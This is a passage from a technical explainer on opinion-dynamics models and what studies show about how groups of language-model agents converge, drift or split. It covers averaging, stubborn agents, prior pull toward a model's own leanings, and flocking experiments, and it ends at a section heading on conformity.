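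This is the case of DeGroot's theorem in which one agent has all the influence on the consensus. The immovable agent listens to nobody, so it forms a closed group by itself. If it influences everyone else, directly or through others, it is the only closed group, and the others converge to its opinion whatever they thought at the start. Abrahamsson, Danev and Larsson (2019), in *Opinion Dynamics with Random Actions and a Stubborn Agent*, prove that this still happens when agents show their neighbours only random actions rather than their opinions.

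*Opinion Dynamics in Social Networks* (2012) shows that if only one agent has any attachment to its first opinion, everyone converges to that opinion, even if that agent also moves toward the others. For example, two agents start at 0 and 100. Each round, both move to the average of their current opinions, except that the first gives 10% of the weight to its starting opinion. After one round they are at 45 and 50, which looks like a compromise, but both then fall by about 5% per round until they are close to 0.

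Two stubborn agents, which never change their opinions, prevent consensus if they disagree. Suppose five agents form a line, with stubborn agents at the ends holding opinions of 0 and 100. If the three between them each repeatedly average their two neighbours' opinions, they settle at 25, 50 and 75. If they instead hear one neighbour at a time, in random order, they never settle, because each keeps moving towards whichever neighbour it heard last. Acemoglu, Como, Fagnani and colleagues (2010) prove in *Opinion fluctuations and disagreement in social networks* that competing stubborn agents can cause both lasting disagreement and endless fluctuation in the rest of the group.

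Agents anchored to their starting opinions have some protection against a stubborn agent. Hegselmann and Krause repeat an example of Friedkin and Johnsen's in which four agents start at 25, 25, 75 and 85, and the third never moves. The others are moderately anchored, and the group ends up at about 60, 60, 75 and 75. Without those anchors, all four would end up at 75. The example is relevant to AI agents because *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors* (Abedini, Mavali and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Friedkin-Johnsen model closely matches the behavior of groups of language-model agents, and that one very stubborn agent can dominate such a group.

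### Negative influence

An agent might also move away from what some of its neighbours think. *Dynamics over Signed Networks* (Shi, Altafini and Baras, 2017) describes this with an influence graph in which each link is positive or negative. Agents attract each other across positive links in the usual way. The two common rules for negative links lead to very different outcomes.

Both are easiest to write with the Laplacian, a matrix L that adds up each agent's disagreements with its neighbours. Entry i of Lx is the sum of xᵢ − xⱼ over all the neighbours j of agent i. Averaging with a step size of α is then

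x(t+1) = x(t) − αLx(t)

In a signed Laplacian, a negative link adds a different term to this sum. Under the opposing rule, it adds xᵢ + xⱼ, so the agent moves towards the opposite of its neighbour's opinion. The opposing rule requires a scale with a neutral zero, such as one from −3 for "against" to 3 for "for". Under the repelling rule, a negative link adds −(xᵢ − xⱼ), so the agent moves directly away from its neighbour.

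The opposing rule produces two opposite camps if the graph is structurally balanced, meaning that the agents can be divided into two camps with only positive links inside each camp and only negative links between them. Equivalently, every loop in the graph contains an even number of negative links. Suppose that agents 1 and 2 have a positive link, both have a negative link to agent 3, and the three opinions start at 6, 3 and 3. If the steps are small enough, the opinions end up at 2, 2 and −2, so agents 2 and 3 finish on opposite sides of 0 even though they began with the same opinion. But if all three links are negative, the graph is not balanced, and all three agents end up agreeing on the neutral position, 0.

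Under the repelling rule, two agents with no other links move apart faster and faster. In a larger group, positive links can offset the repulsion. Suppose agent 2 has positive links of strength α to agents 1 and 3, which repel each other with strength β. The gap between agents 1 and 3 is then multiplied by 1 − α + 2β each round. With α = 0.2, the group reaches consensus if β is below 0.1, and the gap grows without limit if β is above it. Shi and colleagues prove that such a critical strength exists whenever links are mutual and the positive links alone connect the whole group. If the positive links don't connect the whole group, any amount of repulsion drives the opinions apart from almost every starting point.

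In an experiment with a scale from −3 to 3, the agents' scores can't grow without limit, so they would presumably cluster at the ends.

### Interrupted links and noise

Moreau's theorem allows links to come and go, but influence that fades too quickly can still leave a gap between agents. In an example from Hegselmann and Krause, agent 1 never moves and agent 2 gives it less and less weight over time. If the weight in round t is 1/t, starting at t = 2, the gap after round 100 is 1% of its original size and keeps shrinking toward zero. If the weight is 1/t², about half the gap remains forever. The gap closes only in the first case because the weights 1/t add up to infinity, while the weights 1/t² have a finite sum.

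Motsch and Tadmor construct a case in which five agents stay connected at all times but end up with three different opinions. As the gap between neighbouring groups approaches the maximum distance at which agents influence each other, that influence fades to zero. This happens only from very precise starting opinions, so it is unlikely to appear in an experiment, but it proves that staying connected does not guarantee consensus.

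In *Consensus and Flocking in a Class of Cucker-Smale Systems under Communication Failures*, Bonnet and Flayac (2020) prove that flocks can form despite intermittent link failures if the links are mutual and influence fades slowly enough with distance. They also require that the graph of links, averaged over a sliding window of time, be connected with at least some minimum strength in every window. For example, if the link between birds 1 and 2 works only in odd seconds and the link between 2 and 3 only in even ones, the three birds are never all connected at once. But over any two seconds each link works half the time, which satisfies the condition. A failed link does more damage in a flock than in a group that only exchanges opinions, because the birds drift apart while it is down and influence each other less when it comes back.

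Noise is a different problem, since noisy agents may hear each other all the time and still never agree exactly. For the two noisy agents in the previous section, the gap kept fluctuating with a standard deviation of about 7.7. If averaging multiplies the gap by λ each round and each agent's random error has a standard deviation of σ, the general formula is

σ√2 / √(1 − λ²)

Those agents had λ = 0.4 and σ = 5. With the same σ, the figure rises to 16 at λ = 0.9 and 50 at λ = 0.99. So the same noise causes much more disagreement in a group that converges slowly. But noise can also undo a split. For the five agents that froze at 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, a random shift of only 0.15 would let two of the groups influence each other again, so the Hegselmann-Krause result that splits are permanent applies to agents without noise.

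Even without noise or failures, alignment is hard to prove when influence has a limited reach. In open space, two birds can start out of range of each other and fly apart forever. Shvydkoy (2023), in *Statistical Approach to Self-Organization*, considers a space that wraps around, so that a bird leaving on one side comes back on the other. The conjecture is that the whole flock aligns from almost every start, meaning that a random start has probability zero of being an exception. Shvydkoy proves this for two birds, and for any number of birds that stick together permanently when they meet. For larger flocks whose birds don't stick together, Shvydkoy proves only that at least two birds align.

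### Patterns to look for in experiments

Two lasting camps could come from bounded confidence, anchoring, immovable agents or negative links. Slow averaging between two subgroups would also look like two lasting camps for a while. Changing a neighbour's opinion by different amounts can distinguish some of these causes. An anchored agent shifts in proportion to the change, however large, whereas an agent with a confidence radius stops responding once the neighbour's opinion is outside that radius.

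| What changes in the model | Pattern it produces |
|---|---|
| Agents ignore opinions beyond a fixed distance | Often several groups, each in full agreement and further apart than that distance |
| Agents stay attached to different first opinions | Opinions usually move closer, then settle at different values |
| One agent never moves | Everyone else ends up at its opinion |
| Several agents never move and disagree | The rest spread out between them, or keep fluctuating |
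| Agents move towards the opposite of some neighbours' opinions | Two opposite camps if the graph is balanced, otherwise everyone at neutral |
| Agents move directly away from some neighbours | Consensus if the repulsion is weak enough, otherwise a growing gap |
| Links fail for too long or fade too fast | Movement dies out before the gap closes |
| Every update includes random error | A gap that fluctuates but never closes, and a shared position that drifts |

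## The view that language-model agents average their neighbours and so agree

A convergence theorem applies to any group whose updates meet its conditions, whatever the reason they do. The gap between the extremes therefore closes whether a programmer wrote an averaging rule into every agent or training left a model with a tendency to move partway towards what it reads. Moreau's theorem doesn't require knowing the weights that agents give their neighbours.

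So the complexity of language models is a weak objection. Abedini and colleagues object more persuasively that fixed weights leave out verbosity and rhetorical skill, which can give one agent's message more influence than another's. But uneven or shifting weights mainly change the position a group reaches, and under Moreau's conditions the group still agrees. To refute the averaging view, a critic has to show that agents often don't move towards what they read, or that something other than their neighbours also moves them.

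For anyone who does know the weights, the view also predicts how fast the agents will agree and on what.

### Agents told to meet at a number

The best evidence that language models choose averaging without being told to comes from one of the earliest studies, *Multi-Agent Consensus Seeking via Large Language Models* (Chen, Ji and colleagues, 2023). The researchers gave each GPT-3.5 agent a random number between 0 and 100, called it a position, and told the agents to gather, without suggesting a method. In every round, each agent saw the others' positions, wrote brief reasoning and picked a new position. The agents most often chose the average of everyone's current positions. Across 2,400 runs with groups of two to eight agents, the final value was usually close to the average of the starting positions, and it varied less in larger groups.

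Most of the failures also resemble behaviour known from the theory. Some pairs of agents kept adopting each other's position and swapped places indefinitely. Groups with several agents prompted to be stubborn could split into clusters. If one agent couldn't see the others but they could see it, directly or through another agent, they all ended up at its position. One failure has no counterpart in the DeGroot model. An agent wrongly concluded that the others were all heading for 81 and went there itself, and the others gradually followed.

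However, these runs show only how GPT-3.5 agents reach agreement when that is their assigned task and they have little reason to prefer, say, 40 to 60.

A newer experiment of the same kind went much worse. In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) asked groups of Qwen3 agents to settle on a whole number between 0 and 50. Only 41.6% of 600 runs succeeded, even though no agent was trying to disrupt them. The larger of the two models succeeded in 67% of runs and the smaller in 16%, and many of the failed runs reached the 50-round limit.

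This is weaker evidence against averaging than it seems. A run counted as a success only if all the agents ended on a number that one of them had started with, and the average of several numbers usually isn't one of those numbers. Agents had to consider whether they had agreed on a valid starting value before voting to stop, so a group that had averaged to a new number had a reason to continue until time ran out. Agents also had instructions to look at what most of the others were proposing, which favours following a majority over averaging.

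### Opinions on Bitcoin, veganism and other topics

Yazici and colleagues ran the closest test of the DeGroot model itself. They ran groups of 20 agents for 80 rounds, using Gemini 2.0 Flash, an inexpensive Google model that newer ones have since surpassed. The topics were Bitcoin, euthanasia, veganism, vaping, gene editing, ghosting, remote work and the footballer Cristiano Ronaldo. Each agent wrote its opening statement as someone who loved the topic, hated it or felt neutral about it, with equal chances of each. Most influence graphs were random, usually with a 15% to 35% chance of each possible link. A few were rings, and a few linked every agent to every other.

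The researchers rescaled the opinion scores from a seven-point scale (−3 to 3) to run from 0 to 1, so one point became 0.167. In 50 runs about Bitcoin, the standard deviation of the agents' scores started near 0.4 and fell almost exponentially to about 0.1. Across all 315 runs in which the prompts stated the weights, the standard deviation ended at 0.083 on average, or about half a point on the original scale. Random wording and scoring errors could account for this remaining spread.

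The speed of agreement also matched the theory. Yazici and colleagues counted the rounds it took for the standard deviation to halve and compared this with the halving time calculated from the second eigenvalue. When they averaged over runs with similar eigenvalues, the results lay close to the predicted curve.

Predicted times can differ widely between graphs. If all 20 agents hear one another and give their own opinion 80% of the weight, the second eigenvalue is about 0.79, and disagreement should halve every three rounds. On a ring where each agent hears only its two neighbours, the same self-weight gives an eigenvalue of 0.99 and a halving time of about 70 rounds, which is most of the run. Agents that drifted towards a shared view without influencing one another would take equally long on every graph. The match is therefore good evidence that these agents influence one another, although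 Dhayalkar found that the network doesn't matter in tests of other models.

The DeGroot consensus was a poor prediction of the groups' final opinions, with a root-mean-square error of 0.32, or almost two points on the seven-point scale. When the researchers sorted opinions into for, neutral and against, the model's predictions were right 32% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. With only for and against, accuracy rose to 60%.

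Because the starting stances were evenly mixed, the DeGroot prediction for a group of 20 usually lies fairly near the middle of the scale. An error of 0.32 therefore suggests that many groups agreed on a stance well to one side of the middle.

To find out which side the agents tended towards, Yazici and colleagues ran another 150 experiments on Bitcoin and veganism in which a large majority started on one side. Groups that started mostly against Bitcoin tended to stay against it, but groups that started mostly in favour could still turn against it. Groups discussing veganism drifted towards approval instead. Averaging can reverse a large majority only if the few dissenters have most of the influence, which should be rare on random graphs. The researchers also saw biases in other models.

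A group whose opinions moved outside their starting range would be even stronger evidence against averaging, because *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation* proves that this cannot happen in either the DeGroot or the Friedkin-Johnsen model. But a group that includes both lovers and haters of Bitcoin already covers the whole opinion scale, so its opinions cannot move outside their starting range.

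### How the speed can be right and the destination wrong

A weak bias in the model towards one opinion would explain why one prediction succeeds and the other fails, even though both come from the same table of weights.

Suppose that in each round every agent averages as in the DeGroot model, then moves 5% of the way towards the opinion the language model favours. With a second eigenvalue of 0.8, disagreement would halve every 2.5 rounds instead of every 3.1, a difference that would be easy to miss in noisy data. But the influence of the starting opinions would also shrink by 5% per round, and after 80 rounds less than 2% of it would remain. The group would agree at about the rate the DeGroot model predicts, but its shared opinion would be almost entirely the language model's own.

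On the slow ring, the same pull would cut the halving time from about 70 rounds to 11, so such a pull is easiest to detect in speed data from sparse networks. Yazici and colleagues suggest that the biases come from the model's training, but they didn't fit such a pull, so its strength in their groups is unknown.

### What the stated weights contributed

The prompts make it hard to tell whether these agents would have averaged opinions without being told to. The prompt that stated an agent's weights was repeated after every round and ended with "You form your new opinion accordingly," so it amounted to the DeGroot rule in words.

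Convergence at the DeGroot speed then shows that Gemini 2.0 Flash can follow an averaging instruction fairly accurately, which is informative because it isn't obvious how to give a paragraph about euthanasia 20% of the weight. But it doesn't show that the model averages what it reads without being told to.

Yazici and colleagues also ran 108 experiments without the numerical weights. The final standard deviation was 0.165, or about one point on the seven-point scale, twice as high as with the weights. If these groups started as far apart as the Bitcoin groups did, their disagreement still fell by more than half, so the weights can't explain all of the convergence. But these prompts still described each agent as self-confident or open-minded, and none of the experiments left out both the weights and the personalities.

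The result about speed depends even more on the stated weights. Without them, we can't calculate the second eigenvalue of the weight table, so we have no predicted halving time to compare with the data. Agents that weigh messages in their own way might follow some averaging rule, but we can't tell which one from this experiment.

### Simulated birds and robots

Most studies of literal flocking in language-model agents either measured something other than alignment or built alignment into the setup, although flocking seems like the most direct test of this view.

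In *Challenges Faced by Large Language Models in Solving Multi-Agent Flocking*, Li, Menon and colleagues (2024) told five GPT-3.5 agents to form a flock in a given shape while keeping a set distance apart. In nearly 60% of the tests with a circle, the agents all gathered at one point. One agent reasoned that it would move to the average position of the others while staying 5 units away from them, and then moved into the middle of the group. Agents also failed in simpler tests. When a single moving agent had to stay 10 units from a stationary one, it sometimes kept drifting away. In one such test, it seems to have overlooked a minus sign in its own coordinates.

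The agents failed to flock, but their behaviour fits the averaging view rather well, because they averaged their positions even when the task required them not to. The result doesn't test the Cucker-Smale model's own prediction, since birds in that model average their velocities and stay apart. Li and colleagues controlled only positions and didn't measure whether velocities aligned.

*LLM-Flock* (Li and Zhou, 2025), a follow-up, got stable formations by adding a rule for agreement. Each robot's language model first draws up a plan for the whole formation. The robots then send one another their plans, along with a score for how many neighbours each has. If a robot's best-connected neighbour has a higher score, the robot adopts that neighbour's plan. It then claims the nearest free place in the new plan, and its language model steers it there step by step.

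With this rule, robots running each of the five language models that Li and Zhou tested moved towards the intended shapes, some faster and more accurately than others. Without it, robots running OpenAI's o3-mini followed conflicting plans and ended up in disorganised positions. The agreement on a plan therefore came from ordinary code, not from the language models. The code made each robot copy a better-connected neighbour's whole plan, which isn't averaging.

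*Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI* (2026) reports something similar for agents that exchange numbers while a few of them try to prevent agreement. Prompted agents often failed to agree even when fewer than a third were disruptive, a level at which classical algorithms can guarantee agreement. Adding a classical consensus filter around the language models restored agreement in groups where every agent received messages from every other agent.

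Other studies put the alignment rule in the prompt. *LLM-Powered Swarms* (2025) uses the three standard flocking rules: keep apart, stay together and match the neighbours' velocity. The GPT-4o birds in *Multi-Agent Systems Powered by Large Language Models* eventually flocked about as well as ordinary simulated birds, but only after the prompt also explained compass headings, asked for reasoning before the answer and told the birds to turn in the shorter direction. In the measured runs, 25 of the 30 birds followed ordinary code, and the five GPT-4o birds tended to stay at the edges of the flock.

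A group of agents can also score well on a flocking benchmark without ever moving in a common direction. *Benchmarking LLMs' Swarm intelligence* (Ruan, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 models whose agents could see only a small area around themselves, and the models generally scored highest on flocking. But the flocking score measures how closely the agents' arrangement matches a target shape, such as a hollow square.

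The newest test, *Controlling Collectives of AI Agents in Reasoning Space with Spatial Transformers* (September 2026), does measure velocities. Each robot ran a small language model, Qwen3-1.7B, and received a command such as "go east". When 64 robots also received their neighbours' positions and velocities as text, the flock broke into 15 groups and flew at half the intended speed. It did better with no communication at all. The descriptions of the neighbours took up most of the model's reasoning and left little for working out which way to go.

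The same researchers had a much stronger model, Claude Opus 4.8, control the whole team centrally. It interpreted the command perfectly, but as the team grew, the flock broke up and the model more often returned the wrong number of instructions for the robots. The version that kept up to 1,024 robots together relied on a separate network they had trained to combine information from neighbours. No published test seems to have given each member of the flock its own frontier model and let that model decide whether to align with its neighbours.

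If a group of agents has a fixed network and weights stated in the prompts, as in the Gemini experiments, a designer could reasonably use the second eigenvalue of the weight matrix to estimate how many rounds of discussion to run. But it would be a mistake to use the matrix to predict what the agents will conclude.

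## The view that the model's own leanings decide the outcome

The Gemini groups that Yazici and colleagues ran may have missed the predicted opinion because of prior pull. This is a model's tendency to move towards an answer its training favours, regardless of its neighbours' answers.

In its simplest form, prior pull adds one term to the DeGroot model:

x(t+1) = (1 − q)Wx(t) + qp

Here p is the favoured opinion and q is the share of each update that goes towards it. The formula resembles the Friedkin-Johnsen model, in which each agent is pulled towards its own starting opinion. Copies of one model are instead all pulled towards the same p, so they still reach consensus there. If q is 0.3, the influence of the starting opinions halves in about two rounds.

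Probine and colleagues estimated the strength of this pull from simulated arguments among 30 agents about climate change, vaccines or gun control. Adding a shared favoured opinion to the fitted rule cut the error in the predicted mean opinion by 81% to 88% for Llama 3.1 and by 56% to 66% for Qwen3. It also reduced the error for Gemma 3, except on climate change. Including homophily and attachment to first opinions improved the predictions very little.

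For Llama 3.1 on gun control, the model's favoured opinion had 29% of the weight in each update and the neighbours' opinions had 0.4%. With these weights, on a scale from −1 (against) to 1 (in favour), a group whose members all start at −1 would end up at about 0.63, and a group that starts at 1 would end up at about 0.87. For Gemma 3 on the same topic, the neighbours' opinions had much more weight, at 16%, and the favoured opinion had 17%. But a bias in the method that scored the posts would have the same effect on these figures as a leaning in the model, so they may not measure the leaning alone.

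Some evidence points the other way. *Opinion dynamics and mutual influence with LLM agents through dialog simulation* reports that the DeGroot model closely fits conversations among Qwen2.5 and DeepSeek V3 agents. But such a fit can hide a leaning. If the DeGroot weights are estimated from those conversations, a pull towards a favoured opinion can show up as extra weight on the agents who started near it.

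Averaging can't move a group outside the range of its members' starting views. In *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation*, three agents diagnosed a disease from a list of symptoms, then reconsidered five times after reading a neighbour's answer. In one run with Llama 3.1 70B, confidence in the correct disease rose from 0.60 to 0.93, higher than any agent's starting confidence. It moved more than 0.10 outside its starting range in 77% of the Llama runs, but in only about a quarter of the runs with Qwen3-32B and gpt-oss-20b. A rule that gives each agent a hidden favoured answer predicted new Llama runs much better than averaging did, but it was no better than averaging for Qwen and much worse for gpt-oss.

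Agents can grow more confident without having a leaning. Two doctors who separately suspect the same disease have good reason to be more confident once they compare notes. But copies of one model that have all read the same symptoms are hardly independent, so their agreement justifies less added confidence.

### Measuring one exchange at a time

Dhayalkar, who makes the most sweeping case that the model decides the outcome, tested the idea by measuring single exchanges instead of fitting a rule to whole conversations. The tests used eight open models, with 0.5 billion to 9 billion parameters, and 45 claims: 15 true ones (for example, that octopuses have three hearts), 15 popular myths and 15 open questions.

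In each test, the model read a short chat in which it had apparently already given its confidence in a claim, say 35%. It then read another participant's estimate, say 65%, and gave an updated figure. Dhayalkar combined seven starting figures, seven estimates from the other participant, four ways of wording the message and all 45 claims. In a control version, the model read no message and was only asked to reconsider. This came to 9,135 measurements per model, or 73,080 in total.

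Dhayalkar avoided random noise by calculating the model's average answer from the probabilities it gave to each digit. The result is the model's credence, its confidence in the claim on a scale from 0 to 1.

The realised weight then measures how far an agent moves towards its neighbour:

realised weight = (x′ − xᵢ) / (xⱼ − xᵢ)

Here xᵢ and x′ are the agent's credences before and after the exchange, and xⱼ is the neighbour's credence. An agent that starts at 0.35, hears 0.65 and moves to 0.50 has a realised weight of 0.5. Under averaging, the weight is always between 0 and 1. A move to 0.71 would overshoot the neighbour and give a weight of 1.2, while a move to 0.29, away from the neighbour, would give −0.2. Dhayalkar calculated the weight only where the two credences were at least 0.30 apart, because dividing by a tiny gap gives erratic results.

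| Model | Updates outside the visible range | Strict count | Negative realised weight | Average drift, true claims | Average drift, false claims | Groups on false claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 68% | 38% | 22% | +0.229 | +0.248 | Believe |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 47% | 10% | 19% | +0.100 | +0.096 | Believe |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 22% | 9% | 8% | +0.003 | −0.070 | Reject |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 38% | 13% | 22% | +0.069 | −0.025 | Mostly believe |
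| Gemma 3 4B | 34% | 8% | 13% | +0.102 | −0.015 | Mostly believe |
| Gemma 2 9B | 38% | 5% | 24% | +0.107 | −0.040 | Reject |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 41% | 4% | 14% | +0.187 | −0.088 | Reject |
| Mistral 7B | 35% | 9% | 5% | +0.050 | −0.084 | Reject |

Between 22% and 68% of updates landed outside the range between the two credences, which cannot happen under averaging. Dhayalkar also ran real groups of 12 agents for eight rounds, and the gap between the highest and lowest credences grew in 6% to 26% of those rounds, depending on the model.

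The first column overstates how contrary the agents are. In one in seven tests, both credences were the same, so any change fell outside the range. The models also changed their answers when they only had to reconsider. The strict count therefore includes only updates that left the range in the opposite direction to this unprompted change. It is under 4% for Llama, so about nine in ten of Llama's updates that left the range went in the same direction as its unprompted change. The same is true of most such updates in every model except the smallest.

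Prior pull can also produce the negative realised weight that Dhayalkar describes as active repulsion. Suppose an agent at 0.5 would drop to 0.3 if it reconsidered alone, but drops only to 0.4 when it has a neighbour at 0.9. The realised weight is −0.25, even though the agent ends up closer to the neighbour than it would have alone.

The wording of the messages also affected the outcome. Dhayalkar compared simulated groups that were identical except that members stated their estimates neutrally, with certainty, hesitantly or at length. Groups of Qwen2.5 3B finished at an average credence of 0.30 when members sounded certain and 0.61 when they sounded hesitant. In one matched set of runs, the wording alone changed the result by 0.85. Length had much less effect on this model, with groups finishing at 0.50 after long neutral messages and 0.45 after short ones.

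This alone is compatible with averaging, because if the wording changed only how much weight an agent gives its neighbour, the group would still settle somewhere between its starting opinions.

### Small drifts that add up

If two copies of a model exchange credences and each moves the same fraction of the way towards the other, their mean stays the same. In Dhayalkar's measurements the mean usually changed, and the drift in the table is the average change. For Qwen2.5 0.5B, the mean rose about as much on myths as on facts, so Dhayalkar attributes the rise to blind assent rather than to weighing evidence. Llama's mean rose on true claims and fell on false ones.

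Dhayalkar then argues that even a small drift decides the outcome if it repeats. If every round adds a fixed amount b to a group's mean credence m, then after t rounds

m(t) = m(0) + bt

until the mean reaches 1. With a drift of 0.05 per round, a group that starts at 0.3 is certain after 14 rounds, and one that starts at 0.7 is certain after 6. The starting opinions affect only how long it takes. If the claim is false, initial doubt delays the error but can't prevent it.

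Dhayalkar simulated groups of 10,000 agents, in which each agent heard from one random neighbour per round for 30 rounds. Groups of the two smallest Qwen models became confident in false claims regardless of their starting beliefs. Groups of Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B ended up believing them in 83% and 88% of runs, and the real 12-agent groups of these two models finished at 0.73 and 0.79. The other four models rejected the false claims. For Qwen2.5 3B, this is weak evidence of good judgement, because its confidence drifts downwards in general. Its real groups also ended up doubting the true claim that water expands when it freezes.

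However, Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B had slightly negative average drifts on false claims. At a constant −0.025 per round, a group of Qwen2.5 7B agents starting at 0.5 would reach 0 after 20 rounds, yet most simulated groups came to believe the claims. The argument also fails for Mistral, whose drift of −0.084 would take a group from 0.5 to 0 in six rounds, but whose real groups were still at 0.47 after eight.

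The mismatch may arise partly because the averages cover 15 myths and four wordings. The group runs used only two myths (that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon and that people use 10% of their brains), and the real groups always used neutral wording. Across all the claims in the simulations, groups of Qwen2.5 7B finished at 0.76 with neutral wording but at 0.48 with assertive wording.

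The drift can also depend on the agents' current credences. The average drift gives equal weight to all 49 combinations of credences, but agents that nearly agree encounter only the combinations where the two credences are close. If the drift is +0.03 in the seven combinations where the credences match and −0.03 in the other 42, the average is about −0.02, but a group that has reached agreement will drift upwards.

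So constant drift is a poor assumption. *Debate or Vote* (2025) instead leaves out the model's own leanings and assumes that agents learn only by counting their neighbours' answers. It proves that if an agent's neighbours on average share its belief, the agent's expected belief doesn't change in the next round. Because the theorem covers only agents without leanings, it doesn't rule out the drifts that Dhayalkar measured.

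Prior pull seems more realistic than either. It moves the group's mean, m, by q(p − m) per round. This shift shrinks as the mean approaches p and changes sign beyond it. With q = 0.1 and p = 0.75, a group at 0.3 rises by 0.045 in the first round and a group at 0.7 by only 0.005. Both converge to 0.75, well short of certainty.

This matters for Dhayalkar's advice to test a model in pairs, measuring its drift on known false claims, before using it in a group. Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B would both have passed if judged by their average drift. A safer check would use the claims and wording of the intended task and also test a few small groups.

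### Does the network matter?

Dhayalkar's *Network Topology Does Not Matter* simulated groups on 27 influence graphs, from sparse to dense, and found that connectivity explained essentially none of the variation in the groups' final mean credence. In the real groups, changing the graph moved the final credence on false claims by at most 0.11, while changing the model moved it by up to 0.82.

The measure of connectedness was algebraic connectivity, the second-smallest eigenvalue of the graph's Laplacian. In their account of the classical theory, *Consensus and Cooperation in Networked Multi-Agent Systems*, Olfati-Saber, Fax and Murray (2007) state that this number measures how fast a group converges, and that in the standard case the group converges to the average of its starting values. Chen, Michelusi and colleagues (2026) relate it to the second eigenvalue of W in *Distributed Consensus,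 Optimization, and Learning under Communication Constraints*. If every agent gives each neighbour the same small weight β, that eigenvalue is 1 minus β times the algebraic connectivity.

With β = 0.05 and 12 agents in a ring, the algebraic connectivity is about 0.27, the second eigenvalue is 0.987, and disagreement takes about 51 rounds to halve. If every agent hears every other, the connectivity is 12, the eigenvalue is 0.4, and disagreement halves in less than one round. Both groups end up at the mean of their starting opinions, because each agent receives as much attention as it gives, which keeps the mean constant.

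So classical theory also implies that connectivity should explain almost none of the variation in the final mean. On a graph with hubs, the best-connected agents have more weight, but if opinions are unrelated to position in the graph, the weighted average of 10,000 agents will still be close to the unweighted one. Dhayalkar's result on networks is therefore not evidence against averaging.

The effect of the starting mean is much better evidence. Under averaging without committed agents, a group that starts 0.1 higher should finish 0.1 higher. For the two smallest Qwen models and Llama, a higher start barely changed the finish. For four others, 17% to 49% of the starting difference remained at the end. Only Qwen2.5 3B stayed close to the classical prediction over 30 rounds.

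With prior pull, the two findings about networks fit together. When the weights preserve the mean, the group's mean follows

m(t+1) = (1 − q)m(t) + qp

and the network doesn't appear in this equation. The slowest-shrinking disagreement, meanwhile, falls each round by a factor of (1 − q) times the second eigenvalue, which does depend on the network. The network therefore affects how soon the agents agree, and the model's leaning determines what they agree on. Dhayalkar's test of final means doesn't contradict the match on speed in the Gemini groups.

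In a third study, *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026) examined both speed and outcome. They simulated up to 100,000 agents with response rules taken from four language models. The agents played a naming game, in which pairs of agents choose between two words and score points if they match. Groups based on the model QwQ-32B took between 1.3 and 12.2 times as long to agree when each agent had only four neighbours as when any two agents could meet.

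The same word won regardless of the network in 40 of the 42 combinations of model and word pair that always reached consensus. Both exceptions involved GPT-4o. Its groups nearly always settled on "she" over "he" when every agent could meet every other, but usually on "he" when each agent had four neighbours. This reversal became more reliable as the groups grew, which rules out chance, so a network can occasionally determine the outcome. The classical theorems don't cover these agents, because they choose between words instead of averaging.

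### Agents that refuse to move

Under averaging, a committed minority should gradually win over everyone else. If 10% of agents stay at 0.95 and the others move halfway towards whichever neighbour they hear, a group that starts at 0.5 would reach about 0.85 after 30 rounds.

In Dhayalkar's simulations, by contrast, committing 10% of the agents to 0.95 moved the final mean by at most 0.15, but it made the groups agree less often. The share of runs that reached consensus fell from 91% to 17% for Qwen2.5 3B and from 100% to zero for Llama, though only from 100% to 83% for Gemma 3 4B. Dhayalkar concludes that committed agents split a group rather than persuade it.

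The pull of the model's own leaning would explain why committed agents don't win the others over. If committed agents pull the rest 5% of the way towards 0.95 each round, and the model's leaning pulls them 30% of the way towards 0.1, the rest settle at about 0.22.

The evidence that committed agents break up the group is weaker. Dhayalkar counted a run as a consensus if the standard deviation of the credences ended below 0.12, but didn't specify whether that calculation included the committed agents. If it did, a run with 1,000 committed agents at 0.95 and the other 9,000 agents all at 0.14 would have a standard deviation of about 0.24 and count as a failure, even though only the committed agents disagreed with the rest. This would also explain why consensus fell most in the four models that reject false claims, since their groups end up furthest from 0.95.

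Committed agents did much better in the naming game. Passaro and colleagues found that such agents could overturn an established word, and that the share of committed agents needed depended greatly on their position in the network. In networks with large hubs, the median share was 3% when they occupied the hubs, 16% when they were placed at random and 35% when they occupied the least-connected positions.

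### Larger models and real conversation

Dhayalkar's models are far smaller than those companies now use for demanding agent work, and the method is hard to apply to frontier models because their token probabilities are often not fully available. Size alone doesn't determine the outcome even among the eight models Dhayalkar tested, since Qwen2.5 7B accepted myths that Qwen2.5 3B rejected. In Yang's tests of frontier models, some kept their own answers on settled facts but averaged on debatable questions.

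The agents also exchanged very little information, since each belief was a single number and each message gave a percentage without reasons. The runs with 10,000 agents used no language model. They used a fitted rule that interpolated between the measured responses to the nearest combinations of credences. This rule predicted the next move of real agents better than DeGroot averaging, whose error was 1.3 to 4 times as large. But small errors in a fitted rule can add up over 30 rounds, just as small drifts do, and Dhayalkar could check the rule only against groups of 12 that ran for eight rounds.

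More recent models can also shift a group's consensus when agents communicate in full sentences, even on a topic the models have no strong view about. In *Bayesian Belief Layer for Controllable Opinion Dynamics in LLM Agents*, Akbar, Platnick and colleagues (2026) stored each agent's belief as a number outside the language model and updated it with a fixed rule. The language model only put beliefs into words and judged how strongly other agents' statements supported each side. The topic was a fictional policy question, and each group had 20 agents with a mean starting belief of 0.50.

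When the agents were easy to persuade, groups using GPT-5.4 reached consensus at 0.50, as averaging predicts. Groups using Claude Sonnet 4.6 ended up at 0.15, and groups using Llama 4 Scout at 0.01. Akbar and colleagues traced the difference to small, one-sided mismatches between what agents believed and what their listeners took them to mean, which accumulated with each statement. A group can drift to an extreme even when its agents follow an averaging rule exactly.

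## The view that agreement depends on a threshold and on group size

Averaging and prior pull both treat an opinion as a number that can shift a little at a time. Spin models suit choices with no middle option, such as which of two file formats to use. A language model's replies are partly random, so an agent will sometimes switch away from the majority's choice. In the statistical-physics view, a group agrees only if its members conform strongly enough to overcome this randomness.

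### Measuring conformity

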